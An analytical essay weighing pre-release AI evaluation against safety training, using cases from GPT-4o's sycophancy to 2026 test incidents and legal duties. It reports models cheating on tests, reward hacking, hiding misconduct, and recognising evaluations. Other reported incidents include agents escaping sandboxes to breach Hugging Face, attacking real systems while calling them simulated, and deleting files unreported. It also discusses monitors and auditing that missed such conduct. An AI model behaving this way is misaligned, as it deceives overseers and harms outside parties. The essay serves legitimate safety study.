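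Reducing sycophancy more broadly took months. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default, and the *GPT-5 System Card* lists less sycophancy among the model's main improvements. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes sycophancy scores, where lower is better, of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 chat model on a fixed set of messages meant to resemble real use. The post also warns that training against obvious flattery may leave a subtler kind that users don't notice.

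OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an October update, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. The company also built new tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

Only part of this cost is due to the April update, because OpenAI would have needed a sycophancy test anyway, and building one before the launch would have cost about the same.

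Withdrawing GPT-4o was harder than undoing one update. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes how OpenAI tried to retire it in August 2025 but quickly restored it for paying users after a backlash. One man credited the model with talking him out of suicide. When OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but petitions against the decision had more than 20,000 signatures.

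### Harm from the update and harm from GPT-4o

Nobody has published an estimate of how many people the April update hurt. The screenshots show it gave bad and sometimes dangerous answers, and OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health, emotional dependence and impulsive actions. The update also damaged trust in ChatGPT, though no figure exists for that either.

There is much more evidence about GPT-4o over a longer period. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Those conversations took place over months, and some began before the update. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died in April 2025, had started discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March.

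Even a precise count of crises during those five days wouldn't show the update's effect. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so some users would be in crisis during any five days, whichever model they were using. Measuring the effect would require comparing users who received the update with similar users who didn't. OpenAI's A/B test had two such groups, but the company says the test lacked the signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

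The lawsuits also concern much more than this update. Raine's parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) in August 2025, and seven more cases followed in November. Lawyers seeking to combine the eight said all involved GPT-4o and harms in or after April 2025. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) granted the request in February and brought 12 cases together. The plaintiffs blame heightened sycophancy, persistent memory, human-like mannerisms and inadequate safety testing.

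Later lawsuits make broader claims. In *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), Kristie Carrier sued over the death of 24-year-old Alice Carrier. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, the suit treats the April rollback as a sign of a problem present throughout the months Alice used ChatGPT. A federal case over a killing and suicide in August 2025 also concerns months of use, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that it can proceed.

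Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. They cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged.

These are allegations, and a court could find OpenAI liable for GPT-4o's general design without deciding anything about the April update. Including every settlement and legal bill would therefore exaggerate the cost of those five days, but counting only the rollback would leave out any lasting harm to users.

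### What would have caught it sooner

OpenAI could have given users' ratings less weight in training. Changing the weight would have cost almost nothing, but someone had to know that it needed changing. The ratings were also useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. To find out which combination of changes caused trouble, engineers could have retrained the model once for each change, leaving that change out, so ten changes would have needed ten extra training runs. But without a measure of sycophancy, they still might not have recognised the best version.

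A sycophancy test before release would have given them that measure. It was feasible, because Anthropic had developed one in 2022 and OpenAI was already working on its own. No company seems to have published the price of such a test, but a rough calculation suggests that running it would be cheap. A run of 2,000 prompts, each using 1,000 tokens to answer and grade, would cost $40 at $20 per million tokens. Staff time would cost far more. Two people working on the test for three months, at $300,000 a year each, would cost $150,000, or 0.03 cents per weekly ChatGPT user.

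Whether the test would have stopped the launch depends on the pass mark. OpenAI hasn't published a sycophancy score for the April update. Users noticed a clear change, so a comparison with the March version would probably have revealed it. But using the March version as the pass mark would have left that version's milder sycophancy in place.

OpenAI could have given more weight to the testers' judgement without running a new test, because it had already paid for their time. Doing so would have delayed the launch, and testers will sometimes worry about a model that turns out to be fine. If a delay costs D and releasing a defective update costs H, waiting is worthwhile when the chance that the testers are right is greater than D/H. For example, if a delay cost $2 million and a defective update cost $40 million (both invented figures), waiting would be worthwhile if that chance were above 5%.

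OpenAI now says it will block launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. That promise may be hard to keep when safer behaviour makes a product less popular. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

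Building safety into pretraining might not have helped, because the sycophancy came from rewards added near the end of training. A sycophancy test and better rewards would have worked best together, since engineers need the test to choose the rewards.

### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could quickly end the harm from its update because it hosted GPT-4o on its own servers. A developer that has published a model's weights can release a corrected version but can't make people switch to it.

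Suppose a developer finds a defect five days after release. If it hosts the model, it can withdraw the model that day. If it has published the weights and half the remaining copies go out of use every 90 days, the average copy stays in use for another 130 days (90 ÷ ln 2). People then use the defective model for an average of 135 days instead of five, 27 times as long. The repair may cost the same in both cases, but the harm could be many times greater with open weights. People who want the defect, such as fraudsters it helps, may never switch to the repaired model.

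But hosting also spreads bad updates faster than releasing open weights does. OpenAI sent its update to hundreds of millions of people in two days, without asking them. Users of an open-weight model choose when to replace it, so they can keep an older version that works.

A hosted model isn't always fully withdrawn. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that GPT-4o remained available through the API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. Some users tried to recreate the ChatGPT version they had lost, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026). Withdrawal also comes too late to prevent some harms, such as when a model has already given someone working instructions for a weapon.

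Testing before release is therefore worth more for open-weight models, and so is prevention that resists tampering, such as filtering dangerous knowledge from the training data. A developer could also host a model for a trial period before publishing its weights. Five days of public use exposed the blatant flattery of the April update, but the milder sycophancy of the March version would have needed a longer trial. A developer also can't learn from hosting a model what people will do to it once they can retrain it.

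## What pre-deployment evaluation cost and caught in 2026

A sycophancy test is cheap to run because a chatbot answers each prompt in seconds. Tests of AI agents, which use tools and may work on one task for hours, cost much more. Developers rely on these agent tests to find out whether a model can hack a network or will cheat on its tasks.

In 2026, the computing for pre-deployment tests still cost little compared with training a leading model. Expert time, scarce test material and accidents during testing may well have cost more, but developers publish almost no figures for them. The tests found serious problems but missed others, partly because models cheated or treated real situations as simulations.

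### What tests cost to build and run

Most published prices are for computing, and Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects many of them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives a price for the hardest simulated company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which OpenAI's model broke into in all 12 attempts. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) gives prices for undisclosed software flaws.

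| Item | Published price |
| --- | --- |
| Fastest successful attack on AISI's hardest network | About $50 |
| One agent on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools | $8 to $2,829 |
| One agent on PaperBench, which involves reproducing 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| Nine models on nine agent benchmarks, once each | About $40,000 |
| The same tests eight times over | About $320,000 |
| Building the WMDP datasets and tests | Over $200,000 |
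| One undisclosed software flaw | $50,000 to $100,000 |

The $40,000 paid for 21,730 attempts at tasks, at less than $2 each. Because a single attempt is weak evidence of reliability, tasks have to be repeated, which raises the bill. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's score can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed eight times.

Building a hard test can cost far more than running it. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a cyber benchmark that has models exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He would have to buy the flaws in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each would become a weaker test once somebody published it. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which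 would shift some of the cost and risk to whoever owned the software.

No leading developer appears to have published the share of its budget or computing power that goes to evaluation. The closest substitute is Hugging Face's description of evaluation as a "rounding error" for models that cost $50 million to $100 million to train. Its own prices fit that description, since the $320,000 set works out at about $36,000 per model, or 0.07% of a $50 million training run.

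That percentage leaves out staff, the cost of writing tests, and repeated testing during development. Hugging Face notes that testing every saved checkpoint can cost more than pretraining, at least for small research models. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) estimates that thorough evaluation of AI capabilities costs millions of dollars a year. At $3 million, that would be 3% to 6% of the cost of training one such model.

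### Days instead of weeks

Developers may care most about how long evaluation delays a release. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. They often share one connection with capped use, so they can't run large tests in that time. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, says this happens because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

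Shorter testing costs less but catches a smaller share of defects. In the invented example at the start, a missed defect does $4 million of harm and a caught one costs $0.5 million to repair. Cutting a week that would have caught one defect therefore saves money only if the week costs more than $3.5 million in testing and delay. Cutting it might save money for a company racing a competitor to market, particularly if other people bear most of the harm.

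### What the tests changed

The clearest case of a cheap repair came from testing during training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), staff were worried because the model wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and because it added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Both are forms of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing what the developer intended.

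Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits, changed the training exercises and resumed training. It hadn't detected reward hacking in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training. The comparison suggests that early detection saves training time, but that detection was itself a kind of evaluation.

Evaluating the exercises also found faults. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing them faster than its staff could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month, rebuilt the system and flagged over 10% of the exercises in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It returned them to use only after they were repaired. Anthropic hasn't published what the month cost.

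Other findings had less effect. Anthropic's system cards had reported milder versions of the faults behind the security incidents described below. Claude Fable 5, for example, reasoned its way into price-fixing in a business simulation after earlier calling the practice unethical. That finding did not keep the model off the market.

### How much models differ

On 1 December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

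OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. Rates also varied widely among Google's models. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest rate of the 20.

Such a wide range within one company suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no clear link between cheating and capability, and similarly concluded that training methods matter a great deal. Neither source shows how much a developer has to spend to get from 62.8% to 0.8%.

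An average over 25 scenarios can also hide what needs fixing. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first fault is probably much easier to find and repair.

Gray Swan tests each model as it comes out, so its results usually arrive too late to change that release. They can still guide customers and the developer's next round of training. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which makes it harder for a developer to improve its score by training on them.

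### When models cheat on the test

Cheating by the model can make an expensive evaluation nearly useless. METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how many hours a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested this way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

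| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It instead relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

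Cheating is also common in cyber tests. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and checked every attempt. The models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. Earlier audits of similar tests found cheating in at most a few per cent of the records they checked. A stern instruction not to cheat cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though it made four models cheat more.

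These errors make a model look more capable than it is, so they could lead a developer to pay for safeguards it doesn't need. They also add work. AISI staff check transcripts by hand before publishing a result, because AISI found that models didn't reliably admit to cheating and often left it out of their written reasoning.

Testing agents one at a time can make a model look safer than it is. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents went on to cheat. A company that tests single agents and then sells them as a team could miss most of this cheating.

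### When a model thinks the situation isn't real

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which can distort the result in either direction. A model may behave well because it predicts that someone is watching, or badly because it predicts that nobody can get hurt.

METR worries mainly about models that behave well only for show. It saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI had told it of incidents in which the model tried to hide misconduct. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught this behaviour. If future models showed much less of it, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. By that reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% cheating rate could reflect better training, better concealment or both, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

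Anthropic measured the other distortion in a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Before doing so, the newer models always said, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% implies for real systems.

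A model that mistakes real systems for simulated ones can be dangerous. Mythos 5 had earlier attacked real systems while insisting they were simulated. When Anthropic replayed that episode with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but continued much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

### When testing does the damage

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

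OpenAI had several chances to step in. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a team saw agents accessing the internet without permission in May, and a security alert followed in June. Staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. As with GPT-4o's sycophancy, a bigger testing budget would not have helped if nobody acted on the results.

Faulty tasks contributed too. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and some may have been impossible. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Training had also rewarded some models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, and this habit grew during one of the training runs for the main model involved. Improving the training exercises or removing unsolvable tasks might have prevented some of the damage.

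Nobody has published the total cost. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and that OpenAI expects tighter test security to slow its research. OpenAI also paused some model work and delayed the release of its Astra model, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company.

Anthropic then searched its own records and found four incidents in which Claude had gained access to outside systems during cyber tests. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

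When the outside tests resumed, Anthropic asked testers to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default, and it follows the same rule in its own. That makes testing safer but less realistic, since many customers let Claude use the web.

The cost identity needs a small change to cover such cases. If a round of testing has a probability q of causing an incident that costs H, then:

E = cost of running the tests + q × H

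Suppose the tests cost $1 million and carry a 2% chance of a $50 million incident (all invented figures). The expected cost of testing is then $2 million, twice the budgeted amount.

This strengthens the case for safety training, because a better-behaved model is less dangerous to test. It is also a reason to test earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, since a capable misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests. A developer that tested less would know less about its model's behavior without improving it.

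### Is automation making evaluation cheaper?

AI systems can now check far more material than people could. When Anthropic looked for further incidents, it ran a simple scan over about 481 million transcripts, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged. At five minutes per transcript, one person would need about 380 working years to do that review. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic hasn't said what it cost.

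Existing tests are also getting cheaper to run. Cottier estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year. At the slowest rate, a year later the $320,000 set of tests would cost about $36,000 for a model with the same scores. Developers can also get nearly the same ranking of models from a fraction of the questions. Hugging Face puts the saving at 100 to 200 times for simple question-and-answer tests but only 2 to 3.5 times for agents.

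New models reduce these savings because they outgrow the old tests. Cisco told Axios that it had built its own cyber benchmark because no existing one could properly measure its new models.

Automated checks also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. Anthropic later tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning, but they missed the Mythos 5 attack because they also treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

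Human review can fail even when the software is right. When Anthropic checked its training exercises, automated monitors flagged some faulty ones, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms and the exercises stayed in use.

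## When moving effort from evaluation to training would be justified

A lab that knows its tests miss some defects can improve the tests, or it can improve its training so that fewer defects arise. It should spend its next dollar on training if that would prevent more harm and repair work than spending it on evaluation. The answer can differ between labs and kinds of defect because it depends on how good the existing tests are and what earlier spending has achieved.

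### Ten defects and one extra sum of money

In the invented example used earlier, a model has ten defects and evaluation catches 70% of them, so three escape. If the lab spends extra money on training and prevents 30% of the defects, seven remain, of which 2.1 escape on average. If it spends the same sum on evaluation and raises the catch rate to 80%, 2.0 escape, which is slightly better.

Spending the money on evaluation leaves slightly fewer defects undetected, even though the cost per defect is three times as high as in training. The money prevents three defects in training and catches only one more in evaluation, but evaluation would have caught 2.1 of those three anyway. Spending it on training therefore removes only 0.9 defects that evaluation would have missed.

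If only harm matters, moving effort to training is justified when it would cut the number of defects by a larger percentage than the same effort in evaluation would cut the share of defects missed. For example, raising the catch rate from 70% to 80% cuts the share missed from 30% to 20%, a reduction of one third, so a 30% cut in defects through training would reduce harm slightly less.

Repairs can reverse this result. The table uses the earlier figures of $0.5 million per repair and $4 million in harm per escaped defect. It also shows the results if the catch rate is only 40%, perhaps because models recognise tests and behave better in them.

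| Starting catch rate | Where the money goes | Defects that arise | Defects that escape | Repair and harm, $ millions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | Not spent | 10 | 3.0 | 15.5 |
| 70% | Training | 7 | 2.1 | 10.9 |
| 70% | Evaluation, to 80% | 10 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| 40% | Not spent | 10 | 6.0 | 26.0 |
| 40% | Training | 7 | 4.2 | 18.2 |
| 40% | Evaluation, to 50% | 10 | 5.0 | 22.5 |

At a 70% catch rate, training now costs less overall even though slightly more defects escape, because the lab has only 4.9 defects to repair instead of 8. Evaluation would be better only if the harm from an escaped defect were more than 31 times the cost of a repair, which is plausible for the most serious defects but not for minor ones. If the delayed issue effect makes late repairs more expensive, a lab saves more by preventing defects.

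At a 40% catch rate, spending on training is better on both measures. But a catch rate that low may also mean the tests have a fault worth fixing. If spending the same money on the tests could raise the catch rate above 58%, fewer defects would escape than if the lab spent it on training.

### Measuring the gain from training

The lab needs evaluation to find out whether its training cut defects by 30%. Before the change, tests with a 70% catch rate would find seven defects and miss three. If the training did cut defects by 30%, the tests would find 4.9 on average and miss 2.1. They would also find 4.9 if the training had prevented nothing and had only taught the model to behave well during tests, lowering the catch rate to 49%, but they would then miss 5.1.

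Evaluations could become less reliable as models recognise tests more often. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that signs of test awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Covert misbehaviour became more common when researchers removed this awareness and less common when they added it.

Weak tests therefore strengthen the case for training but make it harder to tell whether the training works. If tests catch 40% of defects, a 30% cut in defects would lower the number found from 4 to 2.8, a difference that could easily be chance. A lab in that position might still be right to spend more on training, but it would be relying heavily on a guess, and it would need better tests to check it.

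### Harm before release

Some of the strongest criticism of pre-deployment evaluation comes from evaluators. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that testing before sale suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer, but a powerful AI model can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it. Thieves can steal its weights, employees can misuse it, and the model may pursue goals that nobody intended. The risk may be greatest for the newest systems, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to use internally first (*AI Behind Closed Doors*, 2025).

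A test just before release comes too late for any of this. METR recommends testing for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use. It also recommends forecasting what the next model will be able to do, improving security and monitoring more closely inside the company. Safer training would help as well, since a stolen model that never learned virology is less useful to the thief. But METR still considers pre-deployment testing probably necessary, and its argument mostly supports moving evaluation earlier.

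Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, has a more detailed proposal. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) is mainly about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals and hides this from its developer. Tests of the finished model will miss scheming if the model misbehaves only when it can get away with it and if nobody can follow its reasoning. Signs of scheming may be easier to see midway through training, before later stages hide them. Outside assessors would therefore examine three things:

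- saved checkpoints
- the training data and rewards
- a record of what the developer changed each time something went wrong

Apollo expects these assessments not to delay releases, because they can run alongside training. If so, they avoid delay, one of the largest costs of late evaluation. But Apollo plans to carry them out itself, so it has a stake in the idea. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in ordinary use, which makes it unclear how to test for one even with full access.

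In a planned trial, six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Among other things, they will study whether training gives models an incentive to undermine the controls on them. The trial will take two person-years of skilled labour, which would cost $600,000 at the $300,000 salary assumed earlier for a sycophancy test. The work is an evaluation of training, so a lab that simply moved money from evaluation to training might cut it by accident.

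*Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) says that Apollo now prioritises research on how scheming arises over evaluations, because testing today's models can't show what the next generation will do. This research aims to understand training, which a lab may need to do before it can decide which safety training to pay for.

### Catching and correcting

*Putting up Bumpers*, an essay by Anthropic researcher Samuel Bowman, argues for relying on detection. Under Bowman's plan, the developer audits a model at several points during fine-tuning. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, the developer looks for the cause, returns to an earlier checkpoint, changes the training and tries again. The developer continues to monitor the model after release.

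Bowman doubts that researchers will soon understand alignment well enough to predict whether a particular attempt will work. If he is right, a lab can't know in advance which preventive measures are worth funding. He is more optimistic about detection, and thinks half a dozen well-made methods should be enough to catch potentially catastrophic misalignment in the first systems with roughly human-expert abilities. He expects this approach to become less reliable for systems that reason much better than people.

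How many dangerous models a set of methods misses depends on whether the methods fail for different reasons. Suppose each of six methods misses half of all dangerous models. If their failures are unrelated, only 1 in 64 dangerous models (0.5⁶) will get past all six. If they all fail whenever a model recognises a test, the six together could miss as many as one method alone.

Bowman acknowledges that each time a lab changes the training to get a model to pass its audits, the model that finally passes is a little more likely to have problems the audits can't detect. He thinks a lab with many excellent auditing methods might repeat the process thousands of times without making its tests much less reliable, while a lab with only two or three might make them unreliable after a handful of attempts. Each attempt could also mean discarding much of an expensive fine-tuning run.

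When Bowman wrote, Claude 3.7 was Anthropic's current example, and he could say that thorough testing would have caught essentially every natural case of misalignment seen by then. The cyber incidents of 2026 make that harder to argue, because Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of such serious misbehaviour. Better audits might have given one, and the plan never relied on pre-release audits alone. Still, the incidents suggest that the catch rate is lower than he hoped, which favours training in the example above.

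### What the advocates of early training ask for

*Alignment Pretraining* presents training on documents about well-behaved AIs as a complement to post-training. It suggests that developers consider alignment as well as capabilities during pretraining, but doesn't propose that they test less.

*Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), goes further. CFG wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to build and to demand safety guarantees before development starts. It points out that later modifications can give a tested model new abilities, and that a dangerous model can leak even if its developer never releases it. Yet it too calls testing before deployment necessary. These groups disagree mostly about where additional effort should go, and very little about whether to stop evaluating.

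### How developers really choose

The rule about the next dollar assumes that a lab buys whatever gives the most safety for the money. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines when that assumption holds. The assumption holds for a developer that cares about safety but has to hurry because of a competitor. It can also hold for a developer that cares less, if its safety-minded employees can insist on changes up to some total cost and choose the changes themselves.

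It often fails when the pressure comes from regulators, the public or employees who haven't thought much about the problem, because the developer then has a reason to choose whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost. Redwood Research expects a measure's chances of being adopted to depend partly on how easy it is to explain, who happens to like it and whether outsiders can verify it. Redwood has favoured AI control, meaning safeguards that should work even if the model is misaligned, partly because outsiders can evaluate them more reliably than they can evaluate alignment.

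Commercial pressure could distort the choice in either direction. A lab might keep paying for a well-known test that no longer finds any problems because customers expect to see the score. Another might cite research on early safety training to justify cutting tests that delay its releases, without measuring whether the training works on its own models. The second case is more worrying because, if the training doesn't work, the lab would have cut the tests that could reveal it.

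Delay may also be a better basis for comparison than money. Redwood Research suggests judging the burden of a safety measure by how much it slows the developer's overall progress. A test that uses $50,000 of computing but delays a release by two weeks would then count as a large burden, while more expensive work done in parallel might hardly matter.

### Assurance and the law

Safety training gives outsiders no way to check that a model is safe. A company can say it filtered its data, but customers and regulators can't confirm this without examining the data or testing the model. Apollo Research argues that even a thorough internal assessment lacks credibility, because much of the evidence behind it has to stay secret. An independent assessor could review the evidence and publish only the conclusion.

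Leaders of several AI companies called for such assessors in September 2026. In response, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says evaluators should control what they publish, should accept no payment that depends on their findings, and should not be owned by AI companies. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. These conditions cost money, and some of that spending may reveal no defects, but it still has value if it lets other people rely on the result.

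The EU AI Act's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* require developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and to document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a developer €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A recent law postponed other parts of the Act but did not change these powers. The office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after gaining them, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

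Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, they run lighter tests throughout a model's life and a full risk assessment before putting it on the market. The code lists filtering training data as one possible safeguard, but developers must also test whether their safeguards work, including against people who try to remove them by fine-tuning. Outside evaluators normally have to take part. The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, much longer than the few days some testers now get.

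The code allows less testing in some cases. A developer doesn't have to repeat an assessment that is still valid, and can skip outside evaluation for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed. The new model must score no higher than the assessed one on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. A new leading model will rarely meet that condition, however carefully its developer trained it.

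California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, relies more on disclosure. As signed in 2025, it requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both the EU code and SB 53, which suggests that one set of procedures could meet many of the requirements of both.

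These duties set a minimum, so a lab can apply the rule about the next dollar only to spending above it. The minimum may be lower in practice than on paper. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter warning that the most demanding EU duties depend on developers' own declarations and urging the EU to build the capacity to check them.

### Findings that would change the decision

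Several findings would justify moving money from evaluation to training:

- A change in training reduces a defect on held-out tests and in real use, by a larger percentage than the same money would reduce the share of defects that tests miss.
- The improvement survives the training that the lab will do next, including reinforcement learning.
- More testing has stopped raising the catch rate. For example, the lab doubles its testing, but users keep reporting the same kinds of serious defect.
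- Repairs often require the lab to repeat pretraining or another expensive stage.
- Two sets of tests keep finding the same defects, so the lab could drop one and lose little.

Other findings would count against the move:

- The improvement shrinks or disappears when the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested.
- Test scores improve but incidents in real use do not become rarer, after allowing for how many people use the model and what they use it for.
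- Most serious defects are of kinds that nobody had thought to train against.
- Late repairs are cheap and last, as long as somebody finds the defect.
- A modest change to the tests, such as more realistic tasks or a few days longer for outside experts, reveals many defects that the old tests missed.

If testers often find serious defects and the company releases the model anyway, giving them the power to stop a release may be the cheapest remedy.

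## The records and experiments that could test the claim at AI labs

Most of these findings depend on records that AI labs don't publish and may not keep. The software teams in the 171-project study showed that keeping such records takes little time. An AI lab could keep similar records, and could also run experiments in which it decides when a defect appears or where the safety budget goes.

### A defect log

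The table shows what a log could contain, with an invented entry for a coding assistant.

| Field | What staff record | Invented entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour | What the model does, and how often | Says it has run a program's tests when it hasn't, in 6% of long coding tasks |
| Severity | A score from 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Stage of origin | Where the behaviour first appears, and how sure staff are | Reinforcement learning, 40% to 50% of the way through; fairly sure |
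| Discovery | The stage and the means | Pre-deployment evaluation; a tester reading transcripts |
| Staff hours | Finding, diagnosing, repairing, retesting | 40, 120, 80, 40 |
| Agent use | The price of work by AI agents | $9,000, all after discovery |
| GPU-hours | Finding the defect, then everything after | 500, then 6,500 (4,000 of them on two failed repairs) |
| Delay | Days added to the release date | 9 |
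| Side effects | What the repair made worse | Refuses 1% more harmless coding requests |
| Recurrence | The rate after later training | 1% after the next round |
| Harm | Actual harm if the defect escaped, otherwise an estimate | None; an estimated $2 million to $5 million if it had reached users |

At $150 per staff hour and $4 per GPU-hour, the staff and GPU time used after discovery cost about $71,000. If each day of delay cost $100,000, the nine-day delay would add $900,000, so a log that left out delay would omit more than 90% of the repair cost.

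The defect log records the time spent finding the defect separately because that time is an evaluation cost. Tests that find nothing do not appear in the log, so the lab also needs separate running totals of what it spends on evaluation and on prevention.

Counting only staff hours would miss much of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labour. OpenAI updated its figures in a November report with the same main title. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the median researcher's agents then did $2,400 of work a day at list prices, about twice the daily pay of someone earning $300,000 a year.

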